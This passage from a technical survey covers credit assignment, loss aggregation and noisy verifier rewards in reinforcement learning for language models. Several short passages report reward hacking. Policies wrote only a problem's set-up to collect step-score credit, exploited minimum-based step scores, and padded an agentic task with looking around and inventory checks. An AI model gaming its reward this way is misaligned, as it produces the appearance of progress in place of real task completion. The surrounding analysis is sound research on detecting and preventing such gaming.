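The theorem does not extend to Q-functions. In Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's counterexample, the first move leads to state b or c and earns nothing. The second move earns 1 or 0 in b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The best policy goes to b and earns 1. The policy μ also goes to b but always picks the worse second move, so V^μ is 0 at the start, 0 in b and 1/2 in c.

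| Route, with the better second move | True reward | Sum of μ's Q-values | Sum of μ's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained with the Q-values as rewards goes to c and loses 1/3. Adding up the Q-values counts the expected reward from c twice, once on arrival and again as part of the second move. Advantages avoid this double counting by subtracting what was already expected. Labels from sampled continuations estimate Q-values, so adding them up has the same flaw as adding up six scores of 0.8.

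The example is also relevant to a proposal by Setlur and colleagues to reward a step for the progress it makes under a second policy. This can help when the current policy fails from almost every state. A useful step might raise the current policy's chance of success from 1% to 2% but raise the second policy's from 30% to 70%, which is a much clearer signal. If a step's credit includes all later advantages of the second policy, the theorem applies and the expected update keeps its direction. The direction can change only if each step is credited with its own advantage and not later ones. Setlur and colleagues assign credit this way and add it to the usual credit from the outcome.

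The theorem doesn't cover that version. In the example, μ's advantage is 0 for moving to b and 1/2 for moving to c, because μ chooses badly once in b. After the policy has learned the right second moves, the outcome reward favors b by 1/3, while the bonus favors c by 1/2 times its weight. A weight above 2/3 would therefore push the policy toward c, the worse move. Whether rewarding progress helps depends on whether the current policy can use the strengths of the second policy chosen.

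### Scoring a response by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURE, a method that replaces the sum of step scores with the minimum. People who use process reward models to select among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score, and PURE makes training match this practice. Before any baseline is subtracted, every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and later steps get zero.

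For example, if three steps score 0.9, −0.6 and 0.7, summing the scores from each step onward gives credits of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.7. The bad second step gets positive credit because a good one follows it. PURE gives the same steps credits of −0.6, −0.6 and 0.

To implement this, PURE multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight before the usual summation:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

At a low temperature T (0.1 in the experiments), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the ordinary sum is close to the minimum.

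Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step response from training. The first three steps set up the problem and score well, but some later steps contain errors. Under the sum, the first step gets a credit of +2.54 and the first wrong step gets −1.07. The policy learned to raise its reward by writing only the set-up, without solving the problem. Under PURE, all nine credits are negative, and the largest penalty, −0.32, falls on the first wrong step.

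They trained a process reward model on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter math model on about 8,000 problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The other results were:

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC 2023 | Average of the other four |
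|---|---|---|---|
| PURE, no reference answers | 49.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| Verifier only | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| PURE, plus a verifier on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.0% |

Training on the step scores reached the same final accuracy as training on the verifier, and took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. The lead from combining the two is less certain, because it comes almost entirely from one small competition. Zhang, Shan and colleagues, using different training problems, got 70.0% on that competition with the same combination. With two other base models, however, the combination scored about 3 to 4 points higher than the verifier alone. Without a verifier, the policy also exploited the step scores under the minimum rule, starting at about training step 270.

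The shaping theorem doesn't cover taking the minimum of the step scores. If the scores were exactly 1 for valid steps and 0 for invalid ones, this rule would reward responses in which every step is valid. That excludes responses that reach the right answer despite an invalid step, but includes those that make a few true statements and stop before answering. When a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the rule also gives the full penalty for the mistake and no reward for the correction, whereas exact advantages would reward the correction.

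### Finding the weakest link from final answers

PURE needs labeled steps to train its scoring model. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, apply a similar idea to training the scoring model itself, using only final answers. They assume that a response is correct if and only if none of its prefixes contains an error. Their model gives each prefix an error probability pₜ and combines these into one prediction for the response:

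p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Training then fits the prediction p̂ to the outcome. Prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight, and a smaller α increases the difference. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, p̂ is 0.54 at α = 1 and 0.87 at α = 0.2, compared with a plain average of 0.4 and a maximum of 0.9.

Using the maximum directly failed because the last prefix contains the whole response. The model could predict the outcome from that prefix alone, and it gave every earlier prefix an uninformative score. The softer weights make every prefix contribute to the prediction.

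Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that for a small enough α, only the true labels minimize the expected loss. The main condition is that correct prefixes must not be too much more common in wrong responses than in right ones. They used α = 1 in their main experiments, which gave the best result on one part of ProcessBench, but the proof doesn't show that this value is small enough.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best competing method and 32.5 for an implicit process reward model. A similar model trained with human labels scored far higher, at 56.5. One likely reason for the gap is that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer, which breaks the assumption. When the researchers derived each response's label from human step labels instead of the final answer, the method nearly matched a model trained directly on the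 step labels.

The paper tests the scores for finding errors and selecting solutions, and leaves reinforcement learning as an open problem. Since each score describes a whole prefix, differences between neighboring scores would be a natural potential-based reward.

### Verifiers that learn to track steps

A verifier that writes out its reasoning can learn far more from outcomes. Fan, Cong and colleagues train a language model to read a solution, reason about it, label every step and then give an overall verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. GRPO gives every token of the output the same credit, so accurate step checks become more likely only because they tend to lead to correct verdicts.

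This method used 3,200 labeled solutions to raise a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on labels from continuations and from a stronger model scores 78.3. The method depends on written reasoning, since a related 4-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points in the first pass through the data when it reasoned first and 0.7 points when it output only labels.

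The researchers also derive a lower bound on how much information, in bits, the written reasoning contains about the step labels:

information about steps ≥ H(outcome) − H(verdict error) − H(outcome given the steps)

Each H measures uncertainty, given the information available to the model before it starts to reason. If right and wrong solutions are equally likely, the first term is 1 bit. If the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits, and if the step labels fully determine the outcome, the third is zero. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. The bound cannot exceed 1 bit, because the outcome is a single yes or no. Locating an error among ten equally likely steps takes 3.3 bits. The theory therefore explains why the verifier must learn something about the steps, but the evidence that it learns where the errors are comes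 only from the experiments.

Better verdicts don't always come with better error-finding. When Fan, Cong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model's verdicts kept improving while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, probably because it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. Better error-finding also did little to help the 4-billion-parameter model pick the best of eight solutions, with accuracy rising only from 72.8% to 73.3%. The researchers did not use the step labels to train a policy.

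### Asking an untrained model for credit

In November 2026, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, took step credit from a model that they did not train at all. A decision model answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. After each attempt at a task, they asked one called Jev 1.13 whether each step had made progress. They standardized the answers within the group of attempts and added them to the credit from GRPO:

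credit of step k = GRPO credit + w × (pₖ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

A 1.5-billion-parameter policy did household chores in a text game and made purchases on a simulated shopping site. Its success rate rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on the chores and from 59.1% to 72.2% on the shopping. A likely reason is that the scores still distinguish good steps from bad ones when every attempt in a group fails. Every attempt failed in 9 of the first 16 groups on the chores and 14 of the first 16 on the shopping site.

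Each step gets credit only for its own score, so a policy can't gain simply by adding steps with positive scores. But the researchers acknowledge that the method is not potential-based shaping and can change which policy training converges to. In the shopping task, for example, an untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so its purchases scored low and its searches scored high, and the credit taught it to search more and buy less. The researchers fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. This baseline depends on the action, which would normally bias the update, but here it removes the unwanted preference for searching, so only the outcome reward affects the choice between kinds of action.

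The source of the scores also mattered. In single runs on the household tasks, the researchers replaced the decision model with a rule that approved any valid step that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. After 60 rounds of training, the success rate was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with plain GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. Under the rule, the agent spent more of its steps looking around and checking its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task.

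## Averaging over responses of different lengths

Once every token has its credit, training must combine the tokens of many responses into one update, and the responses may differ in length by a factor of ten or more. The rule for combining them, known as loss aggregation, determines how much each response contributes to the update, and some rules change what training optimizes.

### Four rules

Take a group of G responses, in which response i has Lᵢ tokens and each token has credit Aᵢ. Leaving out importance ratios and clipping, the response's gradient is the sum over its tokens:

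gᵢ = Σₜ Aᵢ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ)

He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, write the common rules as weighted sums of these gradients and add one of their own:

GRPO: (1/G) Σᵢ gᵢ / Lᵢ

DAPO: Σᵢ gᵢ / Σⱼ Lⱼ

Dr. GRPO: (1/(GM)) Σᵢ gᵢ

VL Norm: (1/M) Σᵢ gᵢ Lᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ Lⱼ^(−α)

GRPO averages over the tokens within each response and then over the responses. DAPO averages over all tokens at once. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant M, such as the maximum response length. VL Norm has a setting α between 0 and 1. Raising α gives shorter responses more weight per token, and α = 0 gives Dr. GRPO's rule.

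Suppose a group contains two wrong responses with the same negative credit, one of 500 tokens and one of 8,000, and M is 8,000. Treating these two as the whole group gives the following weights:

| Rule | Weight per token, short response (millionths) | Weight per token, long response (millionths) | Long response's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1,000 | 62.5 | 50% |
| DAPO | 118 | 118 | 94% |
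| Dr. GRPO | 62.5 | 62.5 | 94% |
| VL Norm, α = 0.75 | 111 | 13.9 | 67% |
| VL Norm, α = 1 | 118 | 7.4 | 50% |

GRPO penalizes each token of the short response 16 times as heavily as each token of the long one. DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight all tokens equally, so the long response contributes most of the update.

DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a common factor. When DAPO's sum runs over a whole batch, this factor changes the size of the update but not the relative weights of the responses, as *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) notes for its own use of the rule. The difference in size may matter less than it appears from the formulas, because Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients.

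### Short correct responses and long wrong ones

The 1/L in GRPO's rule has a precise effect on the training objective. The token terms in gᵢ add up to the gradient of the log-probability of the whole response. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation and treating the baseline b as fixed, the expected update is therefore

E[ ((R − b)/L) ∇log π(y) ]

This is the same gradient as giving each response a reward of (R − b)/L. With b = 0.5, a correct response gets +0.001 if it has 500 tokens and about +0.00006 if it has 8,000. A wrong response gets −0.001 or about −0.00006 at the same lengths. Training therefore favors short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

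*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO to remove it. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) objects that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. The derivation above already accounts for this, because the extra terms are part of the response's log-probability and the factor 1/L remains.

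The bias favors shorter responses when the chance of success is above the baseline b, and longer ones when it is below. Suppose the policy has reached a prefix from which it succeeds 90% of the time, whether it finishes at 500 tokens or at 8,000. With b = 0.5, a token that leads to the early finish gets an average weighted credit of 0.4/500 = 0.0008, and a token that leads to the late one gets 0.4/8,000 = 0.00005, so the policy learns to finish early. If the chance of success is 10%, the credits are −0.0008 and −0.00005, so the policy learns to keep going. At 50%, both are zero. A baseline normally has no effect on such choices because it shifts the credit for every option equally. Here the shift is divided by the response length, which depends on the choice.

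Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the two rules by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems. Responses grew longer under both rules as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward leveled off. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were substantially shorter and its accuracy was similar. These results fit the theory, but Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

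DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and the model's responses lengthened throughout training. Given this result, Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the optimizer may have caused part of the growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. They also found that the base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning.

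### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's other division changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the effect exactly for rewards of 1 and 0, setting length aside. Let μ be the share of correct responses in a group, so that the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). Let D be the average gradient of log π(y) over the correct responses minus the average over the wrong ones. The correct responses contribute μ × (1 − μ)/σ times their average, and the wrong ones contribute the same multiple with a minus sign. Since μ(1 − μ) = σ², the update is

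with the division: σD

without it: σ²D

In a group of 8 responses, σ is 0.5 if 4 are correct and 0.33 if only 1 is. If D is the same size for both prompts, the second has 66% of the first one's weight under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO still gives hard prompts less weight than evenly split ones, but more than they would have if training followed the average success rate.

With very large groups, GRPO maximizes the average over prompts of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of p. Raising p by one percentage point then counts 2.3 times as much at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5. The effect is weaker in practice. In groups of 8, about two-thirds of the groups for a prompt with p = 0.05 contain no correct response and provide no learning signal. This reduces the ratio to about 1.3, by Bay and Yearick's figures.

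This is a distortion only if the goal is to maximize the average success rate. Each prompt's term still rises with p, so the division changes the trade-offs between prompts, but improving on any one prompt still raises the objective. A developer may want more weight on hard problems, and in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 very simple prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The extra weight on nearly solved problems is harder to justify.

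He et al. tested Dr. GRPO's length rule with and without this division. Leaving out the division changed accuracy by −2.6 to +1.9 percentage points across six settings, with no clear pattern.

### Noise that grows with length

Dr. GRPO's rule removes the length bias but lets long responses dominate, and their gradients are noisier. He and colleagues argue that the variance of gᵢ is roughly V × Lᵢ, where V is the variance that one token contributes. This assumes that every token contributes equally and that the contributions are uncorrelated. The contributions are nearly uncorrelated because ∇log π averages to zero over the possible next tokens at any prefix, although the credit that all the tokens share can introduce some correlation. The assumption of equal contributions is less accurate, since tokens that the model is almost certain to write contribute very little.

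To check the claim, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 128 responses to one math question. For each response, they computed the gradient for the last layer's attention weights and its squared distance from the average gradient. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to response length. They found the same pattern in a few other examples and in a middle layer. This is good evidence for those questions, but it doesn't show that V is the same for every prompt or stays fixed during training.

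VL Norm applies a standard result from statistics. If several instruments measure the same quantity with different amounts of noise, the best average weights each reading by the inverse of its variance. He and colleagues treat each gᵢ as a noisy reading of the true gradient and find the weights xᵢ that minimize the total variance V Σ xᵢ²Lᵢ, subject to the weights adding up to 1/M. The solution is xᵢ proportional to 1/Lᵢ, which is VL Norm with α = 1. For responses of 500 and 8,000 tokens, their formulas imply that noise relative to the size of the expected update is 2.1 times as large with DAPO and Dr. GRPO as with GRPO and VL Norm.

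They trained models on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and on math problems. The response limit was 3,072 tokens unless stated otherwise, and all four rules kept the division by the standard deviation. Accuracy is the average over eight attempts:

| Task and model size | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO | VL Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountDown, 3 billion | 81.1% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 84.7% |
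| CountDown, 3 billion, limit of 8,192 | 87.4% | 84.1% | 81.9% | 89.8% |
| CountDown, 7 billion | 82.7% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| Math, 3 billion | 50.9% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| Math, 3 billion, limit of 8,192 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 49.8% | 51.0% |
| Math, 7 billion | 57.3% | 57.8% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

VL Norm did best in five of the six settings, but its margins on math are small. The researchers used α = 1 for CountDown and α = 0.75 for math. They picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test problems, which may exaggerate differences between noisy runs.

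### Is VL Norm unbiased?

At α = 1, VL Norm and GRPO give the responses in a group the same relative weights, although He et al. describe VL Norm as unbiased for any α and GRPO as biased. VL Norm's update is then GRPO's multiplied by H/M, where H is the harmonic mean of the lengths (941 tokens in the two-response example). So if GRPO favors short correct responses and long wrong ones, VL Norm with α = 1 does too.

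The proof assumes that every gᵢ has the same expected value, the true gradient, whatever the length of the response. Any weights with a fixed sum would then give an unbiased average. But Lᵢ is a property of the response, so the expected value of gᵢ can depend on it, most obviously when length correlates with correctness.

Suppose a model can continue a prefix with either a short approach that uses 500 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time, or a long one that uses 8,000 tokens and succeeds 90%. With b = 0.5, the average credits are 0.3 and 0.4, so the long approach correctly gets more credit. Weighting by 1/L changes these to 0.0006 and 0.00005, so training moves toward the less accurate approach. More samples would not correct this. The same objection applies, less strongly, to any α above zero.

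Length correlates with correctness in practice. Fatemi and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,518 tokens in its correct responses to MATH problems and 11,519 in its wrong ones. Some of this gap arises because harder problems need longer responses, but the bias depends on how length and correctness correlate among responses to the same prompt.

He and colleagues also object that GRPO's updates shrink as responses get longer. VL Norm fixes this, since H/M rises with length. If the sum in its formula runs over the whole batch, as it appears to in the published code, VL Norm at α = 1 differs from GRPO only in step size. Its CountDown gains must then come from step size or chance. As a rough comparison, DAPO and Dr. GRPO should also differ from each other only in step size, and their scores are up to 2.2 points apart.

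### One ratio for the whole response

PPO and GRPO compute an importance ratio for each token, to correct for changes in the policy since it generated the batch. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes one ratio for the whole response. It starts from W, the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, and takes the Lth root:

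s = W^(1/L)

The ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Clipping removes the entire response from the update if s rises above a narrow band around 1 when the credit is positive, or falls below it when the credit is negative. The method has made training more stable, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

GSPO's gradient contains the same factor 1/L as GRPO's. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the factor does more damage in GSPO. In GRPO, they say, correct and wrong responses contribute about equally, so their opposite effects on length roughly balance. GSPO clips far more tokens, and because developers commonly set a wider limit for increases in probability than for decreases, the clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate,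 and the 1/L factor makes them shorter.

Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the factor. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with each loss, keeping everything else the same. Responses became longer under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO, while LUSPO prevented the collapse. Length also depended on the training data, since responses grew even under GSPO after they added harder math problems.

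On text problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.3% accuracy with LUSPO and 37.3% with GSPO, and its average response length was 3,940 tokens with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 76.3% on the 2025 AIME with LUSPO and 59.2% with GSPO. The vision-language results are closer, with averages of 45.6% for LUSPO, 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO. The paper lists a gain for LUSPO over GSPO on DynaMath, one of the six tests in those averages, but the scores it reports show a loss of 1.3 points.

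Removing the factor 1/L made responses longer here and shorter in Dr. GRPO's experiments. Both results are consistent with the derivation, because the factor biases training toward shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones, and the net effect on length depends on which have more influence.

LUSPO doesn't remove another effect of length. Chen, Ban and Hsieh, crediting an earlier paper by Shen and colleagues, point out that taking the Lth root makes the correction weaker for longer responses. Suppose every token has become about 0.1% more likely since the policy generated the batch. For a response of 500 tokens, W is e^0.5, or about 1.65. For one of 8,000 tokens, it is e^8, or about 3,000. GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.001, although the long response's probability has increased by a much larger factor.

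Using W directly would let a few long responses overwhelm the update. ReSPO therefore passes it through a fixed function that depends on the sign of the credit:

correct responses: ((1 + W)/2) × e^(1 − W)

wrong responses: √W × e^(2(1 − √W))

Both functions equal 1 when the policy hasn't changed. As W approaches zero, the first rises to 1.36, so training can still recover a correct response that the policy has become less likely to produce. The second falls to zero, because the policy has already become less likely to produce a wrong response. Both fall toward zero when W is very large.

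Length still matters under ReSPO because small changes accumulate over more tokens and push W further from 1. In the example, the 8,000-token response gets almost no weight, and the 500-token one gets a weight of about 0.7 if it is correct. Chen, Ban and Hsieh accept some bias of this kind to reduce noise.

ReSPO helped mainly when training made many updates from each batch. With 32 updates per batch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with ReSPO averaged 51.2% on six math benchmarks, compared with 49.2% for GRPO and 46.2% for GSPO. With 8 updates, all three methods scored between 49.0% and 49.7%.

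### Does PPO lengthen wrong responses?

The original PPO formula adds up the token losses without dividing by response length. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations for language models and found that all five divide by length. They suspect this practice comes from pretraining, where every sequence fills the same fixed context, so the divisor is constant.

Fatemi and colleagues argue that PPO favors long responses when the reward is negative and λ, a parameter of generalized advantage estimation, is below 1. Let r′ be the final reward minus the critic's last prediction. If the critic's predictions barely change along the response, a token m places before the end gets a credit of about λᵐr′. In a long response, these credits add up to about r′/(1 − λ), which is 20r′ at λ = 0.95. The average credit over a response of L tokens is therefore about 20r′/L. With r′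 = −1, this is −0.04 for 500 tokens and −0.0025 for 8,000, so the longer response has the smaller loss.

That argument depends on averaging the token losses. If PPO summed them, both responses would total about −20. A smaller loss for long responses also doesn't show that training moves toward them, because the gradient acts on the probabilities of the sampled tokens and not on the average loss at each length.

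There is a more direct reason to expect the effect, even without dividing by length. Suppose the critic predicts 0 everywhere and the response earns −0.5. A token that ends the response gets a credit of −0.5, while one followed by another 100 tokens gets −0.5 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about −0.003, so training discourages stopping. This lasts only until the critic predicts −0.5 throughout, at which point every credit is zero. Other critic errors can shorten responses, as a badly initialized critic did in the PPO runs of Yuan and colleagues.

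Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned a reward of −0.5. Responses became longer as the loss fell, which is consistent with either explanation. On problems that the model sometimes solved, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. Training on eight such problems cut the average length on four benchmarks from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but only because of a large gain on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on each of the three math benchmarks.

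### How much the bias matters

Several results suggest that the length bias has little effect on accuracy in ordinary GRPO training. Liu, Chen and colleagues found similar accuracy with and without it. In He and colleagues' math experiments, accuracy under GRPO's and Dr. GRPO's length rules differed by a point or less. Liu, Yin and colleagues call the effect "not very significant" under GRPO. They attribute this to the balance between correct and wrong responses but don't test that explanation separately.

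Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran a more demanding test. They updated a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only the correct responses or only the wrong ones, which removes that balance and should make the bias as strong as possible. They then repeated both runs with the length bias removed:

| Responses used for training | AIME 2024, standard GRPO | AIME 2024, bias removed | AMC 2023, standard GRPO | AMC 2023, bias removed |
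|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong | 35.0% | 33.2% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Only correct | 34.0% | 33.7% | 69.5% | 68.7% |

Removing the bias lowered accuracy slightly in all four comparisons. Mu and colleagues don't report response lengths for these runs, so the bias may still have affected length. For the model trained on wrong responses, limiting responses to 8,192 tokens at test time lowered AIME accuracy by 5.3 points under standard GRPO and by 4.9 points with the bias removed. The slightly larger drop under standard GRPO is a faint sign that the bias had made some responses too long.

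A bias that mostly changes length can still matter, because longer responses take more compute to generate in training and in use. It may matter more when correct and wrong responses differ greatly in number or length, as they did under GSPO.

### Choosing a rule

If all responses have the same length, the four aggregation rules differ only in step size. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether bias or noise is the larger problem.

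| Rule | What it optimizes | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Reward relative to the baseline, divided by length | Lengths within a group are similar, or batches are small and noisy |
| DAPO | Average reward, if the sum covers the whole batch; step size falls as responses grow | Batches are large, and smaller steps on long responses help stability |
| Dr. GRPO | Average reward, with a constant scale | Batches are large enough to average out the noise from long responses |
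| VL Norm | The same as GRPO within a group at α = 1; closer to average reward as α falls | Noise is a problem and some preference for length is acceptable |
| GSPO | Similar to GRPO, with a correction that weakens with length | Token ratios make training unstable and lengths don't collapse |
| LUSPO | Closer to average reward, but with GSPO's correction | GSPO is stable but makes responses too short |

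A developer who wants shorter responses can instead add an explicit length penalty to the reward. GRPO's rule is a poor substitute because it favors shorter responses only among those that score above average, and favors longer ones among the rest.

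## Random errors in the outcome reward

The methods so far assume that the score they divide among tokens is correct. Real verifiers make mistakes, and the easiest to analyze are random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A verifier with random errors rejects a fixed share of correct responses and accepts a fixed share of wrong ones, however they are written.

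### How random errors shrink the update

Let FP be the false-positive rate, FN the false-negative rate and r the true reward, 1 or 0. The verifier rewards a correct response with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP, so

expected noisy reward = FP + J r, where J = 1 − FP − FN

J is Youden's index. (The derivation of the policy gradient used the same letter for the expected reward, which is unrelated.) A perfect verifier has J = 1. When J = 0, the verifier rewards correct and wrong responses at the same rate, and when J is negative, it rewards wrong responses at a higher rate.

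The term FP is the same for every response, so the baseline removes it. The remaining credit is, on average, J times what a perfect verifier would give. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected update under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, is exactly J times the update without reward errors. The errors therefore don't change its direction as long as J is positive.

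GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the mean noisy reward is q = FP + Jp and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A correct response then gets an average credit of (1 − FN − q)/σ, and a wrong one gets (FP − q)/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work with the difference between the two, the advantage gap:

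gap = (1 − FN − FP)/σ = J/σ

Two measured verifiers show what this means in practice. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based answer checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so J = 0.90. A judging model had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so J = 0.50. If these errors were random, the gaps would be:

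| Policy's success rate | Perfect verifier | Rule checker | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 |

At a 50% success rate, σ is close to 0.5 for all three verifiers, so the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to J. At other success rates, the type of error matters too. False positives are most harmful on hard problems, where there are many wrong responses to accept. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the judging model rewards about 8 correct responses and 30 wrong ones out of 100. Easy problems are affected most by false negatives. At a 90% success rate, the rule checker rejects about 9 correct responses out of 100, along with the 10 wrong ones.

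### Learning, drift or collapse

Rad and colleagues turn the gap into a prediction about the whole course of training. In their simplest model, a response is a single choice between right and wrong, controlled by one parameter z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average update to z is p(1 − p) times the gap, and a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The success rate therefore changes at the rate

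dp/dt = η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, the success rate rises toward 100%. If J is zero, it only drifts with sampling noise, and if J is negative, it falls toward zero. The same holds in a fuller version of the model with many ways of being right or wrong.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems with GRPO. They used unit tests as the true verifier and flipped its verdicts at random. Each setting ran five times for 1,410 steps, starting from an accuracy of 12.8%:

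| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model learned at every positive J, barely changed at zero and collapsed just below it.

The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because false positives do more harm here than false negatives. The advantage gap explains this better than the account by Rad and colleagues, who connect it to how fast the remaining errors disappear late in training. Their own formulas imply that those errors should disappear faster with a verifier that has no false negatives. At the initial accuracy of 12.8%, the advantage gap is 1.56 with 70% false negatives and 0.68 with 70% false positives. The true difference is probably smaller, since many groups of 8 contain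 no reward when the verifier rejects 70% of correct responses. On problems that the policy usually solves, the formula for the gap predicts that false negatives do more harm.

### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate": if J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change where it ends up. They estimate that training at J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. Solving their equation for the two verifiers measured on MATH-500 shows that the delay isn't constant. These are training times relative to a perfect verifier:

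| Rise in success rate | Rule checker (J = 0.90) | Judging model (J = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% to 90% | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 90% to 99% | 2.5 times | 5.0 times |

False negatives slow the last part of training. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as the policy's accuracy approaches 100%, and dividing by σ enlarges the credit of the few remaining failures. Correct responses that the verifier rejects keep σ from shrinking, so the share of wrong responses falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the training time.

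The equation also describes only the average update. At J = 0.5 and a 50% success rate, doubling the number of steps moves the policy as far as error-free rewards would, but accumulates twice as much variance. Keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes about four times as many responses in total.

When the training budget is limited, a delay can therefore lower final accuracy. The experiment above also can't rule out a permanent loss, because it stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the runs would have ended.

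A penalty for drifting from a reference model, known as a KL penalty, lowers the endpoint even with unlimited training. Training stops where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the reference model, and noise weakens only the first. In El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis, the success rate settles where

log-odds of p = log-odds of p_ref + J/(βσ)

p_ref is the reference model's success rate and β is the strength of the penalty. With p_ref = 30% and a very strong penalty of β = 2, the success rate settles at 54% with a perfect verifier, 51% with the rule checker and 41% with the judging model. With β = 0.1, all three end above 99.9%. By this formula, a weak penalty can't explain a large loss of accuracy.

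### How much noise models tolerate

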